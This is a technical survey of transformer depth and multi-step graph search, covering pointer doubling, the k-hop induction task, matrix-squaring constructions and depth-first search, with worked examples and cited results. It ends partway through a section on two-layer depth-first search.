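# How many transformer layers are needed for lookahead and path search

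## What a transformer layer can do and what it means to look ahead

The transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It passes a text through a stack of layers, one after another, and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. To produce a longer answer, the program picks a piece, appends it to the input and runs the network again. The network's designers choose the number of layers, called its depth, before training, and that number is the same for easy and hard questions. Any computation the network must do before the next piece is picked has to fit into those layers.

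How much lookahead fits in a given number of layers is easiest to measure on graphs. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them, and an experimenter can set exactly how many steps it takes to find a path from one node to another. Many other problems can be represented as graphs. In a chain of deductions, each rule "if A then B" is an edge, and in a board game, each legal move is an edge. The answer also bears on how far a language model can plan without writing its plan down, which matters to people who hope to supervise models by reading what they write.

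### Inside a layer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in the graph experiments, single node names. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), so each position in the text has one vector. Each layer then adds the result of its computation to these vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in terms of this running sum, called the "residual stream".

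A layer does its work in two steps. The first is attention, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at position $i$ by one learned matrix to get a query, and the vector at each position $j$ by another to get a key. The better a query and a key match, the larger their product. A function called softmax turns the products into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and the head then adds to position $i$ the sum

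$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^{(\ell-1)} W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j^{(\ell-1)}$ is the previous layer's output vector at position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that selects what to copy. When one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, the head in effect looks up the position whose key best matches the query and copies information from it. A layer usually has many heads, which run in parallel on the same input vectors.

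The feed-forward step comes second and processes each position separately, with no access to the other tokens. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common view of this step as a key-value memory, in which learned patterns in the incoming vector trigger learned additions to it. The step can therefore recall something from training. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into scores for the next token.

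The condition $j \le i$ under the sum is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the mask as adding minus infinity to every forbidden product before the softmax, so that its weight becomes zero. Standard language models use this mask. If a prompt lists a graph's edges in random order, the tokens of an early edge therefore cannot attend to later edges, and only the tokens after the list can attend to all of it.

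### Why a second lookup has to wait

Suppose a prompt lists three edges, A→B, B→C and C→D, then names A, and the correct output is D, the node three steps from A. In layer 1, the second token of each edge can copy the token before it, so the position of B in the first edge now holds "B, preceded by A". In layer 2, the final position, which holds A, has a query that matches "preceded by A", and the head copies B to the final position. The query for the next edge must contain B, and a layer computes all its queries from the previous layer's output, so the model can't look up C until layer 3 or D until layer 4. Extra heads in layer 2 would not speed this up, because they would all start from a vector that holds A but not yet B.

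*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which a head in the first layer writes into the residual stream and a head in the second layer reads what it wrote. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel between layers and positions.

The example leaves open whether the final position must do every lookup. While the final position fetches B, the position of C in the second edge could read the first edge and store that C is two steps from A. Pointer doubling builds on such parallel lookups.

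*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that one attention layer cannot reliably compute $f(g(x))$, a dependent lookup, for arbitrary functions on $n$ values when $H(d+1)p < n \log n$. Here $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the length of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits per number. The result needs some condition on size. Sanford and colleagues point out that if the vectors were as long as the input, one layer could gather the whole input at a single position, and the feed-forward step, which can be any function in their model, could then compute the answer.

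With more layers the proofs get much weaker. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that a causally masked transformer with $L$ layers cannot compose $L$ functions in sequence if $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$. For two layers and $n$ of one million, the right-hand side is about 1.06, and every real network has a larger $Hdp$. The theorem describes what happens as problems grow without limit. It also concerns functions of two arguments. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that proving a bound for plain chains of facts appears to be an open problem, though its own experiments suggest that more steps need more layers.

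The limit of one dependent lookup per layer is also specific to the standard design. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) constructs a single modified attention block that composes $m$ functions.

### The path-finding task

The usual test comes from *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024). The input is a list of directed edges (arrows) that form no loops, followed by a start node and a goal node that can be reached from it. The output is a single token, the next node on a path from start to goal. Because the edges come in random order, the main models in that work have no causal mask, unlike most language models, and any edge can attend to any other.

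Saparov and colleagues also state the task in words. If Alice is a mammal, she is warm-blooded, and she also has fur. If she has fur, she sheds; if she is warm-blooded, she can shiver; if she is a bird, she is warm-blooded. The task is to prove that Alice can shiver, given that she is a mammal. The correct next step is "Alice is warm-blooded". But "Alice has fur" also follows directly from "Alice is a mammal", so choosing between them requires looking one rule ahead, to what follows from each.

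A model that writes out its path node by node gets a fresh forward pass for each node, but it still has to look ahead at forks. Where there is no fork, it only has to find the edge that leaves the current node. At a fork, the right exit depends on edges further along, so if the model must name the next node now, it has to search those edges within the current forward pass. Otherwise it guesses, and a wrong guess leads down a branch that never reaches the goal. Saparov and colleagues note that language models tend to make errors or hallucinate after such a wrong turn.

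A model can avoid this by first exploring in a chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out as tokens before its answer. The search is then spread across many forward passes, so the number of layers matters far less. We focus here on cases where the model has to commit without a chain of thought.

### Lookahead

Saparov and colleagues measure the difficulty of one such decision by its lookahead. Let $P$ be the path from start to goal, and let $S_i$ be the other paths from the start that share no further node with $P$. With lengths counted in edges,

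$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}.$$

The definition takes the minimum because a search from the start can identify the correct first step in two ways. It can reach the goal, which takes $|P|$ steps, or it can follow every wrong branch to its end, which takes as many steps as the longest of them, and choose the remaining first step. In the example about Alice, the right path has two edges (mammal, warm-blooded, shiver) and the wrong one also has two (mammal, fur, sheds), so the lookahead is 2. Without the rule about shedding, the lookahead would be 1, even though the goal would still be two steps away.

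Lookahead can therefore be much smaller than the length of the path. A path of fifty edges never needs a lookahead above 1 if every wrong turn reaches a dead end after one edge. The number of nodes is an even poorer guide to lookahead. When Saparov and colleagues drew ten million random graphs with 41 nodes, the typical lookahead was 1 or 2, and values above 6 were possible but, in their words, "astronomically unlikely". So a network can score well on large random graphs with hardly any search.

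Theorems tend to use a different quantity, the diameter, which is the length of the shortest path between the two nodes that are farthest apart. A bound in terms of diameter has to cover this worst pair, but the question in the prompt may be far easier.

### A star graph, counted two ways

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) proposed a test graph that makes lookahead equal to path length. Several equally long chains leave one centre node, which is the start, and the goal is the end of one chain. The exits look alike, so a model cannot identify the right one by branch length or by the number of edges at a node.

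Take three branches of four nodes each: A1 to A4, B1 to B4 and C1 to C4, around a centre S. The graph has 13 nodes and 12 edges. If edges can be followed in both directions its diameter is 8, from the tip of one branch to the tip of another. Let the goal be B4, so that the correct output is B1. (In experiments the nodes have random numbers for names and the edges come shuffled.) The search can run from either end:

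| Step | Forward from S | Backward from B4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1, C1 | B3 |
| 2 | A2, B2, C2 | B2 |
| 3 | A3, B3, C3 | B1, the answer |
| 4 | A4, B4, C4: goal found | S |

The forward search has to follow three branches at once and keep track of which first node each came from. Backward chaining, which starts at the goal, follows only one path because every node on a branch has exactly one predecessor. With only two branches, forward search can also be done with less computation by following one branch and choosing the other if the first misses the goal, as Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) point out in *The Depth Ceiling*.

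Only the first node of the path is hard to predict. Once B1 is in the text, B2 is the only node that follows it, so the model can find it with a single lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan use this difference to explain why training fails, since a network can learn to predict all the later nodes without learning to search.

Xu and colleagues describe a star graph by its number of branches $k$ and the number of nodes $m$ on each branch, not counting the centre. The example is their graph with $k = 3$ and $m = 4$. The right path and each wrong path have four edges, so its lookahead, as Saparov and colleagues define it, is $L = \min\{4, 4\} = 4$. On star graphs, $L$ therefore equals $m$.

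The two conventions differ on when a graph requires lookahead. Xu and colleagues leave $m = 2$ out of their tests on the grounds that it needs no lookahead, since the node next to the goal is the answer and one lookup returns it. Saparov and colleagues' formula gives the same graph a lookahead of 2. More generally, backward chaining finds the first node after $m - 1$ dependent lookups, while Xu and colleagues count $m$ steps because they trace the path all the way to the centre. Where they report "five latent steps", a network could have found the answer with four dependent lookups, plus whatever layers it used to pair up the two ends of each edge.

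Bachmann and Nagarajan first define the length $l$ as the number of edges on a branch, but in their experiments they give each branch $l - 1$ nodes besides the centre. A graph they label with length 5 may therefore correspond to $m = 4$.

### Edges in the prompt and edges in the weights

So far the edges have been in the prompt, where attention can find them. A network can also memorise edges in its weights, the numbers that training sets. To name the currency of the country where the Danube rises, for example, a language model must recall that the river rises in Germany, and then that Germany uses the euro. In the memory interpretation described by Ferrando and colleagues, the feed-forward steps, rather than attention, do much of this recall. The second lookup must still wait for the first. A network that stored the second fact only in its early layers would already have passed those layers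 by the time it had recalled the first.

Layer counts also do not carry over between graphs given in the prompt and graphs memorised in training. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise one very large star graph instead of giving it in the prompt. If the network stored each edge separately, finding the first node of the path would require applying "predecessor of" $\ell$ times, starting from the goal, where $\ell$ is the length of the branch. The networks they examined instead placed the vectors of nodes on the same branch close together, so finding the right exit takes one comparison between the goal and the centre's neighbours. Training can thus build a long chain into the stored facts, which is impossible for a graph that first appears in the prompt.

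### Distance or its logarithm

If each layer extends a search by one edge, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the distance, and 32 layers reach at most 32 edges. Sanford and colleagues prove that far fewer layers can be enough for undirected graphs, whose edges run both ways. If no connected component (a group of nodes that can reach one another) has a diameter above $D$, there is a transformer that identifies the components with a number of layers proportional to $\log D$. Its vectors can be much shorter than the input. When $D$ is 1,000, its base-2 logarithm is about 10, and each doubling of $D$ adds a constant number of layers.

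That theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them, or might produce the slower search instead. The difference between the two searches is very large at the depths of current models. The question is therefore whether the depth a transformer needs to look ahead grows with the distance or with its logarithm, both for the best possible weights and for the weights that training produces.

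## Following a single chain: one step per layer, or doubling at every layer

Both rates of growth appear even in the simplest graphs, where every node has exactly one successor. A search there never has to choose between branches, so distance is the only difficulty. Backward chaining on a star graph also follows a single chain, so any method that works on a chain will also find the first node of the path in a star graph.

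### One step per layer

The three-edge example above uses the obvious method. Layer 1 pairs up the ends of each edge, and then the last position looks up one successor per layer, so a walk of $k$ steps takes $k+1$ layers.

Theorists call this problem pointer chasing. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) formulates it as finding $q^{k}(1)$, the result of applying a function $q$ $k$ times, starting from 1, and solves it by following one pointer per chain-of-thought token instead of one per layer. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer model needs at least $k$ written tokens for $k$ steps, unless its size grows with the length of the input. For facts stored in the weights, a construction in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also uses $k$ layers for $k$ steps.

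If the prompt gives the goal as well as the start, the search can run from both ends. In each layer, one head follows edges forward from the start and another follows them backward from the goal. Both can read from the same tokens, since after layer 1 the second token of an edge holds both of its ends. After $j$ lookups each, the two searches have covered $2j$ steps in total, and the feed-forward step checks whether their current nodes match. (When the distance is odd, the searches cross instead of meeting, so the vector must also keep the previous node from each side.) This reduces the number of layers to $\lceil k/2 \rceil + 1$, which is still proportional to the distance. It only helps with questions that supply the goal, such as whether one node can reach another, so it can't find the node seven steps after A.

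### Pointer doubling

The one-step method follows the chain only at the last position. Pointer doubling, also called pointer jumping in work on parallel algorithms, uses the other positions too.

Suppose for now that there is no causal mask, so that any position can read any other. After layer 1, the second token of the edge A→B holds both A and B. Treat that token as the position of A, with a pointer to B. In each later layer, every such position queries for the position of the node it points to, copies the pointer stored there and keeps it in place of its own. Write $p_j(x)$ for the pointer at node $x$ after $j$ of these rounds:

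$$p_0(x) = \mathrm{next}(x), \qquad p_{j+1}(x) = p_j(p_j(x)).$$

By induction, $p_j(x)$ is the node $2^j$ steps after $x$. For $j=0$, this is the successor of $x$. Suppose the claim holds for some $j$ at every node. Then $p_j(x)$ lies $2^j$ steps after $x$, and the pointer stored there leads another $2^j$ steps on, so $p_{j+1}(x)$ lies $2^{j+1}$ steps after $x$. The induction needs the claim at every node because a round doubles the distance only if the node where the pointer lands has also been through all the earlier rounds.

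The table follows a chain of eight nodes, A to H. A pointer that reaches H stays there, because no edge leaves H. The last column represents the final token of the prompt, which names A as the start.

| After layer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | A |
| 2 | C | D | E | F | G | H | H | B |
| 3 | E | F | G | H | H | H | H | D |
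| 4 | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H |

In layer 2, the final token copies B from the position of A. In layer 3, it copies D from the position of B, which by then points two steps ahead. In layer 4, it copies H from the position of D, which by then points four steps ahead. This covers 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 steps in four layers. The one-step method needs eight layers to cover the same distance, and the two-ended search needs five.

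Doubling also works for distances that aren't powers of two, because the final token can skip layers. To go five steps, it follows pointers in layers 2 and 4 and skips layer 3. Every positive integer is a sum of distinct powers of two, so $k$ steps take $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers. For 1,000 steps, the one-step method needs 1,001 layers, the two-ended search needs 501, and doubling needs 11. Searching from both ends would barely help doubling, since halving the distance saves only one round.

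Doubling makes many pointer updates that the answer doesn't use. In layers 2 and 3 of the example, the seven node positions make 14 updates, and the answer depends on four of them (those of B, D and F in layer 2, and of D in layer 3). The other ten would matter only for a different start, and no position has advance information about which start the prompt will name. If the prompt also contained fifty unrelated chains, their pointers would double too. The unused updates add no computing time, because a transformer runs every layer at every position anyway. But training has to get all positions to do something useful, including those whose own output isn't scored.

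### The k-hop induction heads task

Sanford and colleagues turned pointer chasing into a task on plain strings of letters. It builds on the induction head, a kind of attention head that completes repeated pairs: if "ab" occurred earlier and the text now ends in "a", the head copies "b". In their task the model makes $k$ such completions in a row. For a string $X$, one hop from position $i$ goes to the token just after the most recent earlier copy of the same letter:

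$$\mathrm{find}^1(i) = \max\big(\{0\} \cup \{\, j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i \,\}\big), \qquad \mathrm{find}^k(i) = \mathrm{find}^1(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}(i)).$$

The output at position $i$ is the letter at $\mathrm{find}^k(i)$, or a blank if the search runs out of text.

Their example is the string baebcabebdea, which ends in a at position 12. The previous a is at position 6, and b follows it at position 7, so the one-hop answer is b. From position 7, the previous b is at position 4, and c follows it at position 5, so the two-hop answer is c. No earlier c exists, so three hops give a blank.

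Letters recur, so a letter no longer identifies a position, and the network has to store addresses. In layer 1, every position copies the letter before it. In layer 2, every position finds the latest earlier position whose copied letter matches its own and stores that position's address, which is one hop away. From layer 3 on, every position copies the address stored at the position it points to, so its own stored address is two hops away after layer 3, four after layer 4, and eight after layer 5. In the example, after layer 2 position 12 holds address 7 and position 7 holds address 5, so in layer 3 position 12 copies address 5, where the letter is c.

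Sanford and colleagues state that for every $k$ some causally masked transformer solves the task with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, one head per layer and vectors of constant length. Their proof establishes this when $k$ is a power of two. For other values, the induction in the February 2024 version falls slightly short. With $k=3$, the third layer jumps one hop and reads a one-hop address there, so it reaches only two hops. Rounding the logarithm up instead of down fixes the proof by adding one layer, which doesn't change the growth rate. With address jumps of this kind, $L$ layers reach $2^{L-2}$ hops.

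The constant vector length relies on very precise numbers. The construction places position $i$ of an $N$-token text at the angle $2\pi i/N$ on a circle, so a query for one position has a dot product of 1 with that position's key and at most $\cos(2\pi/N)$ with any other key. The gap is about 0.002 for 100 tokens and about two parts in a billion for 100,000 tokens. With a gap that small, the head has to multiply the dot products by a huge factor before the softmax to put most of its attention on the right position.

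### Why the order of the tokens matters

The construction works under a causal mask because every hop in this task goes to an earlier position, which the mask leaves visible. When a prompt lists a graph's edges, some hops may go to later positions.

Suppose the prompt lists the edges of the eight-node chain in path order, from A→B to G→H. To update its pointer, the position of A must read the position of B, which comes later, so the mask blocks it. The same happens at every other node. Only the final token can attend to the whole list, but the pointers there still advance only one step, so it follows the chain one step per layer. If the prompt lists the same edges in reverse, the mask allows every update.

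Under a causal mask, the direction in which the chain is followed also matters. If the edges are listed in path order, pointers to predecessors all lead to earlier tokens, so they can double. On a star graph whose branches are each listed outward from the centre, the position of the goal could therefore find its exit in logarithmic depth. In a random order, about half of the links lead to later tokens, and the update rule fails at each of them. A position can still combine whatever stretches of the chain come before it, so the mask rules out this method but perhaps not every fast one.

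Sanford and colleagues ran into this when they had to turn a graph with edges in arbitrary order into a string for their task. They wrote each of the $k$ edges as nine tokens and repeated the whole list $k/2$ times, so that the next edge on the route always had another copy further back. For 100 edges, the string is 45,001 tokens long.

A question at the end of the text can prevent doubling even when all the links lead backward. In the task studied in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, the prompt gives a series of lookup tables in reverse order of use, followed by a query $w$. Each step $i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell, i_\ell)$ uses the previous result and one element of $w$ to look up an entry in the next table. The positions that hold the tables come before the query and can't attend to it, so they can't combine two steps in advance without doing so for every possible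 query. Something similar happens when a long list of facts about people precedes the question "Who is the boss of Alice's mother?" Each person has several relations to others, and only the question determines which one to follow at each step.

For this task, $L+1$ layers are enough to compose $L$ functions, one step per layer. With $L$ layers, a causally masked network is subject to the weak size bound from the previous section. Without the mask, on the order of $\log L$ layers are enough, because every table position can attend to the query and compute its pointer before the doubling starts.

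### Whether anything beats the logarithm

Probably no transformer of modest size can follow a chain in substantially fewer layers than doubling needs. Sanford and colleagues show this using massively parallel computation, a model where many machines each hold a small part of the input. In every round, each machine can perform any computation on its own part and then exchange a limited amount of data with the others. A small, fixed number of rounds can simulate one transformer layer, so a very shallow transformer for a problem would give a protocol that solves it in very few rounds.

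Theorists conjecture that telling a single ring of $N$ nodes from two separate rings of $N/2$ nodes each takes a number of rounds at least proportional to $\log N$. The two cases look the same locally, since every node has exactly two neighbours. If the conjecture holds, a transformer that solves the $k$-hop task needs depth of order $\log k$, as long as the number of heads times the vector length stays below $k^{1-\epsilon}$ for some constant $\epsilon > 0$. Even a toy network fails this condition on short chains. With 4 heads and vectors of length 128, the product is 512, so the bound would not apply to chains shorter than 512 hops.

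An unconditional proof may be a long way off. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* argues that proving such a bound for transformers without a causal mask would be a breakthrough in Boolean circuit complexity, where the corresponding questions have been open for decades. Its own bound avoids this obstacle only because the proof relies on the mask.

Doubling also depends on attention between all pairs of positions. A recurrent network reads text from left to right, carrying a fixed-size state from token to token, with one pass per layer. Sanford and colleagues prove that such a network needs either at least $k$ layers for $k$ hops or a state whose size grows at least in proportion to $N/k^6$. They also apply the result to Mamba, a newer design that works as a recurrent network when it generates text.

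Their proof again depends on the order of the text. It puts the first link of the chain in the last block and the last link in the first block. A left-to-right pass reaches the first link only after it has passed the block that holds the second, so following the second link takes another layer. If the blocks were in the opposite order and the start were named at the beginning, a single pass could follow the whole chain. The theorem is also informative only for very long texts. For ten hops in a text of a million tokens, $N/k^6$ is 1, which rules out nothing.

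The same kind of bound applies to two families of faster, approximate attention, one that replaces the attention matrix with a simpler product and one that restricts most tokens to a window of neighbours. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) later introduced a fast approximate attention that can still use doubling. It solves $k$ hops in a number of layers proportional to $\log k$ (plus a constant), with vectors whose length grows as a small power of the text's length.

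### What training found

To test whether training produces the doubling solution, Sanford and colleagues trained causally masked networks of two to six layers, with 4 heads and vectors of length 128. Each input had 100 tokens. The first was $k$, between 0 and 16, and the rest were random letters from an alphabet of four, with no letter twice in a row. Each network was trained for 100,000 steps, with 32 new sequences per step.

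| Layers | Reach at one hop per layer | Reach with address doubling | Largest $k$ learned with small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 16 | 16 (the largest tested) |

The last two columns agree at every depth. The two methods differ only at four or more layers, so the evidence for doubling comes from the bottom three rows. Sanford and colleagues interpret the results as matching $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$. That formula is correct when $k$ is a power of two, but it would let five layers reach 15 hops, and the trained network stopped at 8.

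The attention weights support the same reading. In the six-layer network at $k=16$, individual heads in layers 2 to 6 attended to positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away, compared with 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the construction. These distances come from a single input, but in averages over ten inputs, deeper heads also attended further away. The four-layer network got 61% of its answers wrong at $k=16$, and no head after its second layer had an attention pattern that matched any particular number of hops.

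The result is easier to get in this set-up than in a language model, because the vectors were longer than the text, which leaves room for memorising much of the input, and the small alphabet makes a guess more likely to be right. Doubling both the number of heads and the vector length helped about as much as adding one layer but took far more parameters, with 4.0 million in the wide five-layer network and 1.2 million in the narrow six-layer one.

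The difference in scoring matters more. In this task every position has its own answer, so training rewards every position for following its pointers. In the path-finding test only the final token is scored, so the other positions get no direct reward for preparing pointers that the final token might use.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, also trained small transformers on the $k$-hop task, and theirs solved longer inputs than they had seen in training. They compared seven theories of what transformers can compute. One wrongly predicts that this task is hard, because it treats attention as a plain average over earlier tokens and so leaves out lookups by content. Overall, though, predictions of "hard" were much more reliable than predictions of "easy", which often rest on a hand-built construction that training may not find.

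Training doesn't always produce doubling, even on a chain. For two hops with the facts in the prompt, *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes the doubling solution as hypothetical and contrary to its experimental results. Both methods take three layers for two hops, so depth doesn't push training toward doubling there.

Scarce data had a similar effect in Sanford and colleagues' experiments. With 3,000 training sequences, the networks did almost as well as with unlimited data. With 1,000, they overfitted, and neither of the two networks examined had learned to double. The six-layer network still handled three hops far better than the four-layer one, and it had heads in layers 4, 5 and 6 that each moved one hop.

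## Constructions for graphs with branches

Pointer doubling relies on every node having one successor, because then a single pointer can record the node a given distance ahead. If every node has two successors, there can be 4 nodes two steps ahead, 16 nodes four steps ahead and 256 nodes eight steps ahead, and a position would need a pointer to each.

The number of nodes in the graph doesn't grow, though, so in a graph of $n$ nodes, a position can store its node's reachable set as $n$ bits, with a 1 for every node the network has found a path to so far. With 1,024 nodes, a reachable set still takes 1,024 bits, compared with 10 for a pointer. The constructions below differ mainly in whether they store these bits in longer vectors or in extra tokens.

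### Joining sets is squaring a matrix

Let $R_j(x)$ be the set of nodes within $2^j$ steps of $x$, including $x$ itself. The doubling rule becomes

$$R_{j+1}(x) = \bigcup_{y \in R_j(x)} R_j(y).$$

In path merging, $x$ collects the sets of all the nodes in its own set. This finds every node within $2^{j+1}$ steps of $x$, because a path of at most $2^{j+1}$ steps between $x$ and another node has a node $y$ that is at most $2^j$ steps from both ends. So $y$ is already in the set of $x$, and the end of the path is already in the set of $y$.

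Now write the sets as a matrix $M_j$ with a row and a column for each node, where $M_j[x,z]$ is 1 if $z$ is in $R_j(x)$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives

$$(M_j M_j)[x,z] = \sum_y M_j[x,y]\, M_j[y,z].$$

A term in this sum is 1 only if $x$ reaches $y$ and $y$ reaches $z$, so the sum is positive exactly when some midpoint exists. Replacing every positive entry by 1 gives $M_{j+1}$. The starting matrix $M_0$ is the graph's adjacency matrix (a 1 for every edge) with ones added on the diagonal, so that a path may stay at the same node for a step.

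Take six nodes and the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E and E→F. The start is A and the goal is F, so the right first step is C, while B leads only to the dead end D. With rows and columns in the order A to F,

$$M_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_0^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2&2&1&0\\0&1&0&2&0&0\\0&0&1&2&2&1\\0&0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&2\\0&0&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

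The entries of $M_0^2$ count routes of two steps. Row A has a 2 under D because A reaches D through B and through C. It also has a 2 under B because a route can stay in place for one step before or after taking the edge A→B. The last entry of row A is 0 because F is three steps away. Squaring again gives row A as 1, 4, 4, 12, 6, 4. The last entry is now nonzero, so F is in the set of nodes reachable from A.

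The network can choose the next step one squaring before A's own row shows that F is reachable. After one squaring, the row for B has a 0 under F and the row for C has a 1, so comparing A's two successors gives the answer C.

Attention can carry out this multiplication. Let the query at the position of $x$ be its set, and let the key at the position of $y$ be the one-hot vector for $y$. The product of query and key is then $M_j[x,y]$, and if the value is the set of $y$, the head's weighted sum is row $x$ of the squared matrix. Softmax makes the weights add up to one, so a node that appears in only one of 500 sets has a value of about 1/500 in the sum, and the feed-forward step has to turn it back into a 1. If positions also kept the sets of nodes that lead to them, a layer could in principle triple the radius. All of this requires a place in the network for every node, which is impossible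 for a game with too many game positions to list.

### Short vectors and a billion blank tokens

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) put the bits in extra tokens. Their transformer decides whether a directed or undirected graph of $n$ nodes has a path from $s$ to $t$. The prompt contains the adjacency matrix as $n^2$ tokens, each 0 or 1, followed by $n^3$ blank tokens and then $s$ and $t$ in unary, so node 5 is written as five identical tokens.

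The network treats each matrix token as a pair of nodes $(i,j)$ and each blank token as a triple $(i,k,j)$. Layer by layer it fills in two tables of yes-or-no values:

$$B_0(i,j) \iff \text{there is an edge } i \to j, \text{ or } i=j$$
$$C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j) \iff B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$
$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j) \text{ for some } k$$

$B_\ell(i,j)$ is true when a path of at most $2^\ell$ steps leads from $i$ to $j$. This is matrix squaring again, with each product $M[i,k]\,M[k,j]$ at its own token.

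The construction uses triples because the vectors are short. To update the pair $(i,j)$, the network has to check every midpoint $k$, and each check involves two bits at two positions. A head at $(i,j)$ could fetch averages of those bits over all $k$, but those averages don't determine whether any single $k$ has both. So the triple $(i,k,j)$ first fetches its two bits with two heads, and its feed-forward step outputs 1 if both are 1. In the next layer, the pair $(i,j)$ attends equally to its $n$ triples. The average is 0 if no midpoint works and at least $1/n$ if one does. The feed-forward step compares it with $1/(2n)$ and stores the result as 0 or 1.

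Each doubling therefore takes two layers. Another 18 layers prepare the input and read off the answer. The first measures the size of the graph, the next 15 work out which pair or triple each token stands for (by integer division on its position), one more fills in $B_0$, and the last reads off the answer for $s$ and $t$. The total is $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n\rceil$, and Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that $d$ layers can handle any graph with up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ nodes. This bound uses 20 instead of 18 to allow for rounding up $\log_2 n$.

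For 1,024 nodes, that bound gives 40 layers, though the exact count is 38 because 1,024 is a power of two. The network also needs $1{,}024^3$ (about 1.07 billion) blank tokens, on top of about a million tokens for the matrix. By the exact count, 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes and 80 layers for 2.1 billion nodes, a size that Merrill and Sabharwal call "practically unbounded". The blank tokens still limit graph size in practice, since 128 nodes already take 2.1 million of them and 2.1 billion nodes would take about $10^{28}$.

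The bookkeeping also matters at short distances. If the loop stops after $\ell$ doublings, the network finds paths of up to $2^\ell$ steps in $18+2\ell$ layers. A search that takes one step per layer needs no more layers than this for distances up to about 28 steps.

In exchange, the vectors have a fixed length, and one set of weights works for graphs of every size, with the same two layers repeated more times for larger graphs. But the construction idealises attention by splitting the weight exactly evenly among the best-matching tokens. Some of its heads have no causal mask, because the pair tokens have to read the triples that come after them.

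Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks on a chain-like task rather than on graph connectivity. The input is a sequence of permutations of five objects, and the network must output the running product at every position. Among networks of 6 to 24 layers, doubling the length that the best run could handle took about 4.8 more layers. So training can find a solution whose depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, at least when every position has its own scored answer, as in the $k$-hop task. However, training on long sequences from the start failed, and the networks learned only when the lengths grew from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on.

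### Depth-first search in two layers

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, put the bits in the vectors instead. They study depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the goal or gets stuck, then backs up to the last node with an unexplored outgoing edge. Their model writes every move, including backward ones, as a token, so a forward pass only has to choose the next move.

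They first ask whether one layer could do this. To move on from the current node $q$, the network must at least find an edge that starts at $q$. In the prompt, the two ends of an edge are separate tokens. During the first layer, the token for the far end holds only its own name, so the last position can't select it by where its edge starts. The last position would have to retrieve enough information about the whole edge list to find the right edge afterwards.

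The proof makes this precise with two players. Alice holds $M$ arbitrary bits and encodes them in the far ends of $M$ edges, one bit per edge. Bob chooses one edge and makes it start at $q$. If a one-layer network could output the far end of Bob's edge, Alice could send Bob her part of each attention sum, and Bob could add his own part, finish the computation and read off that edge's bit. Alice doesn't know which edge Bob chose, so her message must carry all $M$ bits. The message is on the order of $Hdp$ bits long (heads times vector length times bits per number), so $Hdp$ must grow at least in proportion to $M$. In a dense graph of $N$ nodes, $M$ is on the order of $N^2$.

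This result concerns very large, dense graphs. For 1,024 nodes, the hard case in the proof has 116,281 edges. A layer with 16 heads, vectors of length 1,024 and 16-bit numbers has an $Hdp$ of 262,144, so the bound does not rule it out. If each node has only a few edges, $M$ is proportional to $N$, and the bound drops below the size of Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer network.

With a second layer, the problem disappears. The first layer copies the preceding token into each position, so the far end of an edge now also holds the near end, and each move in the written trace also holds the node it came from. The second layer has two heads:

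- The forward head finds the edges that start at the current node and adds 1 to the score of each far end. It also subtracts 1 from a node's score for every time the node appears in the trace, so a node that the search has already visited ends up at 0 or below.
- The backtracking head finds all moves into and out of the current node. For each move it adds the node before the move and subtracts the node after it.

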